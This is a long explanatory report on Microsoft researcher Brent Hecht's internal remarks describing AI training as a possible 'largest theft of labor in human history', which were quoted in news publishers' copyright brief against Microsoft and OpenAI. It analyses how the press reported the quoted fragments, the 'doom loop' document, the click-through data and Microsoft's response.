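# Brent Hecht's Internal Warning at Microsoft That AI Training Is a Theft of Labor

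## Who is Brent Hecht, and how did his words become public?

Brent Hecht is a computer scientist who leads a team of applied researchers at Microsoft and is an affiliate professor at Northwestern University. He became widely known in September 2026 through a court filing. A group of news publishers is suing Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for training AI models on their articles. Through the lawsuit, the publishers' lawyers obtained internal Microsoft documents in which Hecht described such training as perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". They quoted him at the start of a 92-page brief, and the passage first became public on 17 September.

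### A researcher in a product division

Hecht's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a double degree in computer science and geography from Macalester College in Minnesota, a master's in geography from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a 2013 doctorate in computer science from Northwestern. He taught at the University of Minnesota for three years and returned to Northwestern as an assistant professor in 2016.

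Hecht works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them better. His Northwestern University faculty page, *Brent Hecht*, also lists the related fields of social computing, which deals with systems built from the contributions of many people, such as Wikipedia, and spatial computing, which deals with maps, navigation and other software that depends on location. His CV lists 77 refereed papers on a wide range of subjects. He and his co-authors compared the language editions of Wikipedia, examined fatal and near-fatal accidents involving satellite navigation, and measured how differently two people can read the same emoji. A long series of the papers is about how much technology companies depend on data that ordinary people produce. Of all his research, this is the most relevant to what he later wrote at Microsoft.

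Hecht joined Microsoft in 2019 as director of applied science, nine years after a student internship at Microsoft Research, and in 2023 he also became a partner. At Microsoft, "partner" is a senior employee grade below corporate vice president, and it does not make the holder a part-owner of the firm as it would in a law practice. He works in Experiences + Devices, a product division separate from Microsoft Research, the company's laboratory.

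Applied science in a software company is research intended to end up in a product or inform a decision about one. A team takes a question that ordinary development cannot settle, builds and tests a method, and passes on what works. Microsoft, in its profile *Brent Hecht*, describes his team's subject as AI for "productivity scenarios", which in practice means office work such as writing, meetings and collaboration. His publications from these years include a large study of how remote work changed collaboration among office workers, an analysis of how often people multitask during online meetings, and a 2024 method for estimating from a chatbot conversation whether the user was satisfied.

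According to the same profile, he also co-leads Microsoft's company-wide initiative on the future of work and helps lead efforts to measure AI's value to businesses. He was not an opponent of the technology when he made the "theft" remark, and part of his job was to assess how much Microsoft's AI products helped the customers who bought them.

Northwestern lists Hecht as an associate professor of computer science and of communication studies, but his own website and Microsoft both add "Affiliate" after the title. Microsoft describes the university post as an additional appointment. He held it full-time before he moved to industry.

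Much of the coverage made Hecht sound more senior than he is. Engadget's *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor'* (Dent, 2026) and TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft* (2026) both called him an executive in their headlines, and Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor*, counted him among "top AI executives". The word may have come from the plaintiffs, whose brief calls him "the same Microsoft executive" in a passage Wilkins reproduces. Their lawyers had an obvious reason to prefer it, because a remark sounds more like the company's own when a more senior person makes it.

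The legal news service Law360, in *'Astonishing Theft'*, accurately called Hecht "a Microsoft director", but a reader used to company law could take that to mean he sits on the board. Constantin (2026) is the most careful on this point. Her article for The Next Web, *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, calls him a research scientist and notes that he is neither a board member nor the chief executive. That is right, though "research scientist" alone slightly understates his position, since he runs a team and holds partner rank. He is a senior researcher with managerial duties, some way below the people who decide what Microsoft does about copyright.

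### What the publishers sued over

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, is a program that continues text. Its developers collect an enormous quantity of writing, much of it copied from the open web, including news articles, reference works, forum posts and computer code. They cut this text into short pieces and train the model to predict each next piece. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation more likely. The trained model can write fluently on most subjects and can sometimes reproduce passages from the text it was trained on.

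Developers have to copy texts to train on them, and copyright law regulates copying. Almost all the texts were written by people whom nobody asked for permission.

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in the federal court for the Southern District of New York on 27 December 2023, as Fortune's *New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft* (2023) reported the same day. The current version of the newspaper's complaint, *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), alleges that the defendants copied its journalism on a large scale, gave it particular emphasis when they built their models, and used the copies to make "substitutive products without permission or payment". A reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot has less reason to visit the newspaper or subscribe. Microsoft is in the case both for its ties to OpenAI, in which it holds a large stake, and for its own chatbot, Copilot,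 which it launched as Bing Chat.

Other publishers brought similar suits, and the courts combined these and cases by book authors into one proceeding before Judge Sidney H. Stein. There are now five news plaintiffs: the Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns technology titles such as CNET, PCMag and Mashable. Ziff Davis's involvement is a reason to treat the press coverage with some care. Constantin points out that the plaintiffs are direct peers of her own publication, and they are also direct peers of most outlets that reported the story.

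The defendants' main answer is fair use, a rule of American law that permits some copying of protected works without the owner's consent. A judge or jury weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it turns the original into something new; the nature of the original work; how much of it the user copied; and the effect on its market. Book reviews that quote a few lines easily qualify. Training is a harder case because the developer copies whole works for a commercial product but does not sell the copies. Microsoft and OpenAI argue, in TechSpot's summary, that a model learns from articles much as a student learns from books, and that its output sufficiently transforms the original material. The publishers respond that the output takes their readers.

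### From the companies' files to the public record

According to Constantin, Hecht wrote the words in two separate documents. He did not publish them or make the remarks as a witness for the publishers. Wilkins opens his report with a joke about the threat of perjury, which could suggest that Hecht was speaking under oath.

Hecht's words left Microsoft through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant papers to the other before any trial. Lawyers can demand emails, memos and chat messages, and can question employees under oath in sessions called depositions. The parties fight over these demands for years. In 2024 OpenAI wanted material from the files of New York Times reporters, and the newspaper's lawyers objected to a search through "nearly 100 years" of them in a letter excerpted by Law360. A year later Microsoft and OpenAI sought more than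 80,000 logs from an AI tool that the Times used internally, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times’ Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025). In April 2026 a judge gave the publishers and authors extra time to question an OpenAI employee who had come to his deposition unprepared, according to Law360's case record, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*.

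Most of the material exchanged in this way never becomes public. In large commercial cases, the court usually lets each side mark its documents as confidential, and the opponent may then use them only for the lawsuit. Court filings are normally open to anyone, so a lawyer who wants to quote a confidential document to the judge usually files two versions: a complete one under seal, which only the court and the parties can read, and a public one with the confidential passages blacked out. Whoever wants those passages to stay hidden has to give the judge a reason, such as a trade secret or someone's privacy. American courts require a strong reason when the filing asks for a decision on the merits of the case, because the public has an interest in seeing what a judge relied on.

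The news plaintiffs' brief was one such filing. It asks for summary judgment, a ruling by the judge without a trial, which the law allows when the two sides have no real dispute about the facts that matter. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright cases, dates the motion to 4 September 2026. The publishers asked Judge Stein to rule that the companies had infringed their copyrights and that the fair use defence fails as a matter of law. Constantin writes that redactions covered most of the damaging passages in this first public version.

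Thirteen days later, on Thursday 17 September, a much fuller version of the brief appeared, and outsiders could now read the evidence in it. The Freelance's *The ‘largest theft of labor in human history’* (2026), from the London freelance branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, attributes the unsealing to the court. Some reports, including Katz's *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (2026), gave 17 September as the brief's filing date, but the argument had already been before the judge for almost two weeks.

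The unsealed brief was easy to miss in a case with well over a thousand docket entries. Jason Kint, of the trade body Digital Content Next, spotted it and drew attention to it on social media. His organisation represents online publishers, so he was not neutral, but his posts led readers to the court document, where they could check the wording for themselves. The Financial Times, The Washington Post, 404 Media and The New York Times all published stories the same day, as did Katz at TheWrap and Wilkins at Futurism. At least two of these newsrooms had a stake in the matter. The Times was reporting on its own lawsuit, and the Post has a content agreement with OpenAI.

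Fast reporting led to conflicting accounts of who made a remark about an "existential threat" to publishers. Wilkins named Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, while Katz named Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. A day later, TechSpot described the speaker as an OpenAI executive involved in ChatGPT's development, which fits Turley better. The reports agree on Hecht's name and job title. By early October the story had reached local news sites such as The Corvallis Advocate in Oregon. Its article, *Court Documents Show Microsoft and Open AI Know They're Killing the News* (2026), quotes both of Hecht's "theft" phrases in the opening lines.

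Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the publishers, said the defendants had pushed to keep the documents secret throughout the proceedings, according to *Microsoftchef internt* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report that draws on The Washington Post. Lieberman was speaking for his clients and had every reason to make the secrecy sound like guilt. But his claim about who wanted the secrecy is easy to believe, because the emails and memos came from the companies' own files and the publishers gained nothing by hiding them.

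Wanting to keep a document secret is weaker evidence of a bad conscience than Lieberman implied. Companies mark internal papers as confidential in bulk, often before anyone has read them closely, and some of what this brief contains is commercially sensitive. The publishers allege, for instance, that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine and later ran a web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, on OpenAI's behalf. The second updated public version of the brief, which the publishers filed on 16 October, still blacked out what OpenAI had paid for the index and the crawler, the number of pages crawled, and all of pages 6, 18 and 86. Courts do protect such details. The sentences reporters have quoted from Hecht contain no prices or technical secrets. They were embarrassing, but courts rarely keep a filing sealed for that reason alone.

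## What exactly did Hecht write?

Only fragments of Hecht's writing are public. The publishers' lawyers quoted sentences and phrases from longer Microsoft documents in their own argument, and reporters then shortened them further. The news coverage contains four pieces of his text: a sentence predicting how people will come to see AI models, a phrase about theft of labor, part of a sentence about the economics of content, and a remark about fair use. Most headline writers treated the material as a confession, but some of the wording supports that reading much better than the rest.

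### The "astonishing theft" sentence

Koebler (2026) gives the longest version in *‘Doom Loop’*, his report for 404 Media. Hecht wrote that millions of people worldwide "will soon consider" it "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" that large models are "'hoovering up' all their work". Koebler credits the sentence only to an internal Microsoft document, but Constantin, who quotes from the same brief, names Hecht as the writer.

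Hecht was predicting what millions of people would think, without saying whether they would be right. TechSpot and Constantin preserved this distinction, with TechSpot writing that Hecht "predicted" the reaction. Law360, Colliander and Wilkins left out the millions of people and attributed the accusation to people inside the companies. Law360 described a Microsoft director "calling it" an astonishing theft, and Colliander also presented the words as Hecht's own description of the practice. Wilkins wrote that top AI executives "have admitted" that training required such a theft.

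Hecht may well have agreed with the people he was describing. He did not write that they would be mistaken or unfair, and he chose very strong words for their view. Koebler also quotes Hecht's statement in the document that "almost no one intended for content they created to be used" in this way, "nor are they compensated for its use". Hecht stated these facts in his own voice. They would lead someone to call the practice theft, and he probably offered them as the reason for his prediction.

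Even so, they fall short of an accusation, because a person can accept both statements and still think training is lawful or worth doing. "Intended" is a weaker word than "agreed". Wikipedia editors, for example, release their text under a licence that allows commercial reuse on certain conditions, though few of them can have had language models in mind when they wrote. The statement about pay is not qualified by "almost", and whether it was true without exception depends on when he wrote it, because some publishers now have content agreements with OpenAI.

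Hecht wrote of "all their work" and "content they created", which are not specific to news and would cover forum posts, computer code, photographs and encyclopedia entries as well as articles. The news plaintiffs can fairly count themselves among the people he meant, but he was describing a much larger group, most of whom have no lawyers in this case.

The text around the sentence could change its meaning considerably. If it came from a passage about risks to Microsoft's reputation, it would be a warning about public anger and would reveal little about Hecht's own opinion of the practice. If he went on to say that these people would be right, the headlines would be fair. He might also have made the forecast conditional, for instance on companies still paying nothing. Koebler joins the two quoted passages with "adding", so there may also be text between them.

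### The phrase about labor

The phrase that made the story famous, "largest theft of labor in human history", comes from a different document, according to Constantin. It has no verb, so readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether Hecht was asserting something, asking a question or describing what others thought.

Reporters filled the gap slightly differently. Constantin wrote that Hecht called it "perhaps" the largest such theft, Law360 used "potentially", and TechSpot wrote that generative AI "could be" the largest. All three put the qualifying word outside the quotation marks, so Hecht's own word is uncertain. He very probably used one, though, because the reporters were working from a brief by lawyers who wanted the quotation to sound as damaging as possible and had no reason to add a hedge.

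How much the hedge softened Hecht's charge depends on where he put it. "Perhaps the largest theft of labor" normally implies that the theft is certain and only its ranking is in doubt. With TechSpot's "could be," Hecht might have doubted that it was theft at all. "Potentially" can also mean that the theft had not yet reached its full size. Constantin is the best guide of the three because she says her quotations come from the filing itself. If she put "perhaps" where Hecht had it, he was calling the practice theft and hedging only on whether it was the largest in history.

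On that reading, the phrase is Hecht's personal judgement and the best evidence that he himself thought of AI training as a kind of theft. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because in the other document he had attributed the word "theft" to millions of people, and he could have done something similar here. If he had written "many will see this as perhaps the largest theft of labor in human history", a lawyer who started quoting at "largest" would have quoted exactly the same seven words. The simpler reading is still more likely, because Constantin and TechSpot both present the view as his own, and Microsoft's lawyers have the document and could tell the judge if the brief had attributed other people's views to him.

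TechSpot gives the clearest account of what Hecht was calling theft. He was discussing how AI developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, train on huge quantities of freely accessible web material. That agrees with the "hoovering up" sentence, and it means he was writing about an industry-wide practice in which his employer took part. Wilkins calls the subject "the AI buildout", which is too broad because people also use that phrase for the construction of data centers.

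Hecht's use of the word "labor" puts the focus on the people who did the work, whoever owns the result. "Theft of content" or "theft of intellectual property" would have been closer to the publishers' claim. Copyright protects finished works and often belongs to an employer. A newspaper, for example, usually owns the articles its staff reporters write.

### The supply-chain remark

Most coverage left out a passage that Koebler attributes to Hecht by name. It concerns the use of content "without ways of distributing economic value down the supply chain", which in Hecht's view "necessarily threatens the economic stability of those who create the content". A supply chain usually means the firms that provide a manufacturer with parts and materials, but Hecht was applying the term to the people whose writing and other work go into a model.

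Koebler introduces the quotation by saying Hecht wrote that language models "steal" content, but that verb is Koebler's and appears outside the quotation marks. In the quoted words, Hecht claims that if AI companies use people's content and no money flows back to those people, their livelihoods are in danger. He does not call this theft there, and whether his claim is true does not depend on whether the copying is legal or amounts to theft.

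This is the least hedged of the four fragments. Hecht wrote "necessarily" here, while elsewhere he predicted or qualified. He also hinted at a remedy, since if the threat comes from the lack of any way to share the value, creating one would presumably reduce it. In this passage, at least, he objected to the missing payment and did not say that companies should stop training models.

Another document quoted in the brief, on how Microsoft's AI content strategy had started a "doom loop" that would hurt both its models and the web, also refers to a "content supply chain", according to Koebler. Koebler, Constantin and The Freelance all attribute this document to Microsoft without naming an author. The shared metaphor is weak evidence that Hecht wrote it, particularly since colleagues may have been reading one another's papers.

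### The remark on fair use

Hecht's comment on the law became public in fragments, quoted in a sentence of the publishers' brief that Wilkins reproduces. The publishers' lawyers begin the sentence in their own words, "For Defendants to prevail on this defense". They then quote the single word "would", insert "the same Microsoft executive recognized", and continue with "arguably" and Hecht's phrase "make a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'".

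The lawyers therefore supplied the subject of the sentence. Hecht wrote that something would make a mockery of fair use, and the lawyers say he was referring to a victory for Microsoft and OpenAI on their main defence. He may have written that in other words. He may also have meant a particular argument that a colleague had proposed, or the use of people's work to build a product that replaces them. Lawyers normally replace a vague "this" with whatever it refers to, and a careless substitution would be risky when the opponent has the original. But they have some freedom in how they describe it, and these lawyers would naturally have chosen the description that helped their clients most.

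In Wilkins's version, where the punctuation is garbled, "arguably" is outside the quotation marks. It is probably still Hecht's word, because the publishers had nothing to gain by weakening their own evidence. If so, he thought there was a case for saying that fair use would become a mockery, which is milder than saying that it would. The verb "recognized" is clearly the lawyers' word. People can only recognize something that is true, so by using it instead of the neutral "wrote", the lawyers presented Hecht's opinion as a fact that he had finally faced.

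TechSpot changed the remark further, saying Hecht argued that winning the lawsuit might require the defendants to make a mockery of fair use. This makes a consequence sound like a tactic, as if Microsoft's lawyers would have to ridicule the rule in court to win. It also has Hecht commenting on this lawsuit, which the quoted words do not mention and which he could not have meant if he wrote them before The New York Times sued in December 2023.

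This is the only one of the four fragments that expresses an opinion about law, and the opinion is a layman's. Hecht wrote about "the idea of" fair use, which suggests he was thinking of the rule's purpose rather than working through its four factors. People often believe that a practice violates the spirit of a rule but doubt that a court would forbid it. The missing text might show whether Hecht drew that distinction and whether he was repeating something a lawyer had told him.

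The publishers argue that the internal statements "eviscerate" any claim to fair use, and Wilkins added that Hecht "evidently agrees". Wilkins's claim goes well beyond the quoted fragment. Hecht expressed a view, probably a hedged one, about what some outcome would do to the idea of fair use. He was not addressing the separate legal question of whether his own statements destroy his employer's defence.

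### From the fragments to the headlines

Readers mostly saw Hecht's words in headlines, which quoted little besides the phrase about labor. Hale's *Microsoft exec said AI scraping was ‘the largest theft of labor’* (2026) appeared on the technology site TechRadar. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC) printed *Microsoft and OpenAI workers worried they were helping ‘largest theft of labor’* (2026) on 19 September. The table compares these two headlines with six others. Constantin's article has two titles, and the table uses the one printed above her text.

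| Source | Who is speaking | Verb | What the theft is | Hedge in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | a Microsoft "exec" | "says" | AI training | "might be" |
| Constantin | a Microsoft scientist | "called" | AI training | none |
| Hale | a Microsoft "exec" | "said" | AI scraping | none |
| Dent | a Microsoft executive | "called" | OpenAI's web scraping | none |
| Colliander | a Microsoft manager, "internally" (in Swedish) | no verb of speaking | AI | none |
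| Wilkins | a Microsoft director | "privately admitted" | AI | none |
| AJC | Microsoft and OpenAI workers | "worried" | something they were helping with | none |
| Koebler | OpenAI and Microsoft | "admits" | what language models are "built on" | none |

Only TechSpot's headline kept a hedge, but it put "largest labor theft" in quotation marks, a phrase Hecht did not write. Constantin dropped "perhaps" from the headline but restored it in the article's opening lines. Headlines are short and editors cut qualifiers first, so some loss was to be expected. But several headlines also changed who was speaking or what he was speaking about.

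The Atlanta headline is the furthest from the evidence. It attributes one scientist's words about theft of labor to workers at two companies. It also describes those workers as worried about their own part in the theft, a worry that none of Hecht's quoted words express. Other people quoted in the brief did write uneasily about AI and work. Koebler cites Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who wrote that the company was building "systems that substitute for the labor of the people" who define a society's culture. But Clark was writing about machines replacing people's labor, which is a different complaint from taking that labor without payment.

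Koebler's headline says that the companies themselves admit their models are built on theft. But only someone with the authority to speak for a company can make an admission on its behalf, and Hecht was writing internally as an employee. Microsoft denies that he was stating its position. The article is much better than its headline because it quotes the forecast at length and keeps the words "will soon consider."

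If TechSpot's account is right, Dent's headline for Engadget gets the target wrong, because Hecht was writing about training by Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The phrase "OpenAI's web scraping" would lead readers to think that a Microsoft executive had accused a business partner, when he had included his own employer. Scraping is also only the collecting of pages, while Hecht used "hoovering up" to describe what the models themselves do.

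To "admit" something is to concede, usually reluctantly, that an unwelcome thing is true. The word fits the statements about consent and pay reasonably well, but not a forecast of public opinion. Wilkins's "privately" also suggests that Hecht was keeping a secret from the public, although he had for years been publishing research on technology companies' dependence on other people's data.

Wilkins's opening joke suggests that Hecht spoke under threat of perjury, probably because the brief mixes different kinds of material. Colliander notes that it draws on depositions as well as emails and internal documents. In one deposition, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described how chatbots deliver information directly so that users need not visit the source. An OpenAI engineer testified that "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click", Koebler reports. Hecht was writing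 to colleagues in the remarks quoted, so he could be more candid than a witness, who chooses words knowing that an opposing lawyer will use every answer. He could also exaggerate to get their attention without facing follow-up questions.

By October, coverage had dropped most of the qualifications. The Freelance put "AI confession" in the title of its page and told its readers, who are mostly working journalists, that scraping words and images to train AI "is" the largest theft of labor in human history. It presented this as the unqualified view of Microsoft's director of applied science.

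Hecht appears to have made no public comment. Colliander's summary of The Washington Post's story includes a reply from a Microsoft spokesperson but none from him. His silence is hard to interpret because his employer, Microsoft, is a defendant in a pending lawsuit, which gives him good reason to say nothing whether or not the press has understood him correctly.

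## What was the setting inside Microsoft, and did he speak for the company?

News coverage gives no date for either of Hecht's documents and names nobody who received them. These details matter because a memo that reached Microsoft's leaders before they added a chatbot to the company's search engine would have given them a warning they could act on, while a note that circulated among researchers two years later would be much less significant. The reports contain a few clues about which it was. They also describe other Microsoft papers in which employees worried about the same problem, which help show how widely Hecht's concern was shared.

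### When he wrote, and to whom

Hecht's warning can be firmly dated only to between 2019, when he joined Microsoft, and 4 September 2026, when the publishers filed a brief quoting him. Law360 reports that employees at Microsoft and OpenAI acknowledged "for years" that AI tools would probably replace publishers, but statements by OpenAI staff could account for all of those years. Colliander mentions a 2020 message from OpenAI's president. Harper (2026), in *Microsoft Exec Warned AI Web Scraping Makes A Mockery Of Fair Use*, dates two memos by the head of ChatGPT to February and June 2023 but gives no date for anything by Hecht.

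Hecht's wording narrows the range a little, most likely to 2020 to 2023. He predicted that millions of people would "soon" regard the practice as theft. Programmers, artists and a photo agency had already sued AI developers over training by early 2023, so the prediction fits best before or during that first wave of protest. He also wrote that the people who made the content were not compensated, with no exception for news. That would have been odd long after July 2023, when OpenAI agreed to license articles from the Associated Press. This is only an inference from two short fragments, and a writer in 2025 could still have believed that most people had not noticed what was happening. The two documents may also be years apart.

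Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. It announced a much larger investment in January 2023 and launched its AI search chatbot, Bing Chat, two weeks later. In November 2023 it renamed the chatbot Copilot and began selling large businesses an assistant, also called Copilot, that works in Word, Excel and its other office programs. Hecht's division makes those programs. If he wrote between 2020 and 2022, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI but had not yet released the products that most threatened publishers. If he wrote in 2023, the company was already rapidly carrying out the strategy he was commenting on.

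Most reporters call the papers "documents". Harper calls them "internal memos", which fits the formal style of the quoted sentences better than "emails" or "chat messages" would. But his article is not very reliable on details like this. He credits Hecht with a line that other reporters found in a policy document. He also attributes a remark about users not clicking on links to a 2023 memo, while Koebler says an OpenAI engineer made it in testimony.

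It is even less clear who read the documents. Harper writes that Microsoft employees "debated" whether OpenAI was committing the largest theft of labor in history, which would mean that colleagues read Hecht's remark and answered it. But no other report describes an answer, and the phrase about theft comes from a document that Hecht wrote alone, so the debate is probably Harper's interpretation. There is no public evidence of whether the documents went to Microsoft's chief executive, its lawyers or whoever approved the use of web text for training.

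The reports also don't describe what Hecht recommended, if anything. He may have followed his supply-chain remark with a plan for paying the people whose work the models use, or only raised the problem.

### Who wrote about the "doom loop"

In another Microsoft paper, the author wrote that the company's AI content strategy "has started a 'doom loop'" that would damage both its models and the web. Koebler quotes the author's explanation that it is highly unusual for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers", but that this was "the situation we have created for our LLM business".

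Newspapers and websites pay for new writing with money from subscriptions and advertising, which both depend on people visiting. When a chatbot answers a question from their articles, fewer people visit, so the publishers earn less and produce less. The chatbot then has less new material to draw on and its answers get worse, which is bad for the company that sells it.

This complaint differs from Hecht's, which was about people whose work was used without their consent or payment. The "doom loop" author treated publishers as suppliers whom Microsoft was foolish to ruin, and a manager with no interest in fairness could accept that argument. The author also conceded that the models need these suppliers, by calling them "essential," and that Microsoft was responsible, by writing "we have created."

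Reports differ in how they identify the document's author. Landymore (2026), in Futurism's *Microsoft Director Admitted in Internal Document*, names Hecht. AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* credits an unnamed executive. Koebler, Constantin and The Corvallis Advocate, which reprinted Sarah Scire's article for Nieman Lab, do not name an author.

Constantin's account is the best evidence here. She took her quotations from the brief itself, and her article begins by pointing out that the publishers quote Hecht twice, but she attributes the "doom loop" only to a Microsoft document. She is unlikely to have left out his name if the lawyers had given it, since a third quotation from him would have strengthened her story. Landymore, by contrast, links to a social media post about the filing, and two days earlier his colleague Wilkins had credited a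 remark to the wrong OpenAI executive. Landymore probably assumed that Hecht, the most quoted Microsoft employee, had also written the company's most quotable document. AV Club's description of the writer as an "executive" is no better supported, because nothing in the passage shows the writer's rank.

The author is unknown. It could be Hecht, since he used the supply-chain comparison elsewhere and the subject was close to his research. The publishers' lawyers also had a reason to leave his name off, because criticism looks more widespread when it seems to come from several people.

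Sources also disagree about the origin of the line that large language models "are a product that destroys its supply chain". Harper attributes it to Hecht, AV Club to an unnamed executive, and both Koebler and The Corvallis Advocate to a Microsoft policy document. The last attribution is the most credible because two reporters who closely read the filing agree on it. However, Koebler presents the line as part of the same text as a warning that generative AI might lead to job losses among "the very people who generated the data", while The Corvallis Advocate attributes that warning to separate internal communications.

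The "policy document" is more likely to have been a paper by staff who work on public policy, or a draft that nobody adopted, than a statement of what the company had decided. If the company had formally concluded that its main new product destroys its own supply chain, it would presumably have changed the product.

### What the click-through figures compare

The "doom loop" author had a theory about what chatbots do to publishers, and the brief also contains traffic figures. Microsoft can measure the click-through rate, the percentage of times a displayed link is clicked, for every link that Bing or Copilot shows, and it had kept the results private. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* noted that the traffic figures were redacted in the first public version of the brief.

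Reports of what they show are not consistent:

- Constantin writes that Copilot cut click-throughs to news by up to 94%, according to Microsoft's own data.
- AV Club gives a fall of 83% to 93% for New York Times articles on Bing since AI news summaries came into wide use.
- Koebler writes that clicks to news sites fell by more than 90% on Bing, and says that Microsoft executives testified to this.

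These may well be different figures from the same set of data. Constantin's wording suggests a comparison between links in Copilot's answers and links in ordinary Bing results. AV Club describes a comparison between the same newspaper's links before and after the summaries arrived. "Up to 94%" must be the worst case in some range, whether across publishers or months, so it does not show the typical loss.

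The figures differ more than they seem to. If links used to bring a newspaper 100 clicks, a 94% fall leaves six and an 83% fall leaves 17, almost three times as many. But even the smallest fall would be ruinous for a publisher that depended on those clicks.

Few newspapers depend on Microsoft for readers. Google handles far more searches than Bing, so a newspaper could lose nearly all its clicks from Copilot and notice only a small dip in its total readership. The chatbot also may not account for the whole difference in clicks, because people may bring it quick factual questions that would not have led them to read an article anyway. A fair test would randomly assign the same kinds of questions to ordinary search and to Copilot, but the coverage does not mention one.

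But the drop is too large for this to explain most of it. In *Unlocking the power and potential of generative AI for advertisers and publishers* (2024), a post for its advertising customers, Microsoft said that one ad format in its chatbot drew three times the click-through rate of traditional search pages. Microsoft had picked out that single format to attract advertisers, but the result suggests that people using the chatbot are quite willing to click when they still need what is behind the link, as shoppers do. Someone who asked about the news already has the answer and so has less reason to click.

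### What Satya Nadella said under oath

Microsoft's chief executive described the same change in his deposition. In the brief, as Landymore quotes it, he said that chatbots have "substituted", giving people the information on the AI platform itself "versus needing to go to the underlying source". Landymore supplies the beginning of the sentence himself and has an ellipsis after "substituted", so the exact grammar is uncertain, but it is clear enough that he meant people often no longer need to visit the source.

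Some reporters claimed more than Nadella's quoted testimony supports. Landymore counts him among the Microsoft figures who "admitted" that their models are basically stealing, but Nadella said nothing about theft in that testimony. Koebler names him among the executives who testified that clicks fell by more than 90%. The published quotation contains no figure, though Nadella may have confirmed that number when a lawyer showed it to him.

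Microsoft says the testimony was entirely consistent with its position in the case and concerned general principles, according to Colliander, who cites The Washington Post. The claim of consistency is convincing. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers also quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said the advantage of chatbots "is that they are actually designed to answer your question" and contrasted this with a list of links. Nadella and the lawyer were describing the same feature, which Microsoft is proud of.

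The second half is less convincing, because "has substituted" describes something that has already happened, not just a principle. Nadella was speaking about chatbots in general and not about any one newspaper, so Microsoft can fairly say he did not concede that Copilot had taken readers from the Times. But his remark weakens any suggestion that the "doom loop" author had misunderstood the business, because the chief executive and an unnamed employee agreed on the first step of the loop, that people get the information without visiting the site.

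### "One employee's individual perspective"

In response to the reports, a Microsoft spokesperson told Nieman Lab that Hecht had expressed "one employee's individual perspective", had not offered a legal analysis and was not speaking for the company, according to the article that The Corvallis Advocate reprinted.

Hecht was probably not speaking for Microsoft when he used the word "theft", since his job gave him no say over its position on copyright. The company has taken the opposite position in its official statements. On the day the publishers filed their brief, Microsoft filed its own request for judgment and argued that Copilot rarely repeats their work. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that Microsoft told the judge that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations, or about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the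 news plaintiffs' content.

The count measures how often Copilot repeats an article's wording, so it is weak evidence about Hecht's economic argument or the "doom loop". A chatbot that restates the article's facts in new words would score low on this count and still leave the reader with no reason to visit the newspaper. Microsoft's official figures and its internal papers could therefore both be accurate.

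The phrase "one employee" also covers only Hecht's own documents. It doesn't explain Nadella's testimony or the click-through data, which the company itself collected. Whether it explains the "doom loop" document and the policy document depends on who wrote them. If Landymore and Harper are right that Hecht wrote both, Microsoft's reply is stronger, because most of the alarming sentences came from one researcher with a long-standing interest in the subject. If other people wrote them, several employees had reached similar conclusions about the economics, and Hecht was unusual mainly in his choice of words. The reporting better supports the second possibility.

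In either case, an internal paper is not a company position. Large companies employ people partly to argue about risks, and an executive who reads a pessimistic memo may also receive optimistic ones. The publishers' lawyers chose these passages from a very large body of material, and they had no reason to quote employees who thought AI search would be good for newspapers. Without the rest of the files, nobody outside the case can tell whether Hecht's worry was common at Microsoft.

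Microsoft has since come close to part of Hecht's view in public. In February 2026 its advertising arm published *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web*, which announced a system for paying publishers. The title implies that the present content economy may not last. Microsoft did not mention theft or admit owing anything for past training, but in this post it officially agrees with Hecht that money has to reach the people who produce the content.

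### Paying publishers

Microsoft had bought some material for its AI products before then. In May 2024, for example, the academic publisher Informa announced a deal to give Microsoft access to its content and data. Such contracts suit large publishers with lawyers and valuable archives, but they are of little use to a local newspaper or specialist website that may never get to negotiate one.

The Publisher Content Marketplace, which Microsoft announced in 2026, is an attempt to do this on a larger scale. Publishers set the terms for using their content, and AI companies browse the offerings and license what they want. Microsoft promised that publishers would be "paid on delivered value" and receive reports on how AI products had used their work. Microsoft was the first buyer, for Copilot. By the spring it had opened the marketplace to other AI firms and was acting as a clearing house between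 them and the publishers, according to AdExchanger's *Microsoft to Publishers*.

The payments are for a use of content that the industry calls grounding. When a user asks about yesterday's election, for example, the chatbot searches for current articles and adds relevant passages to the question before the model answers. Unlike training, this does not change the model's parameters. A Microsoft presenter drew this distinction for AdExchanger, describing training data as the deep initial pool drawn from what people have already published online, and grounding as the use of current, trusted sources.

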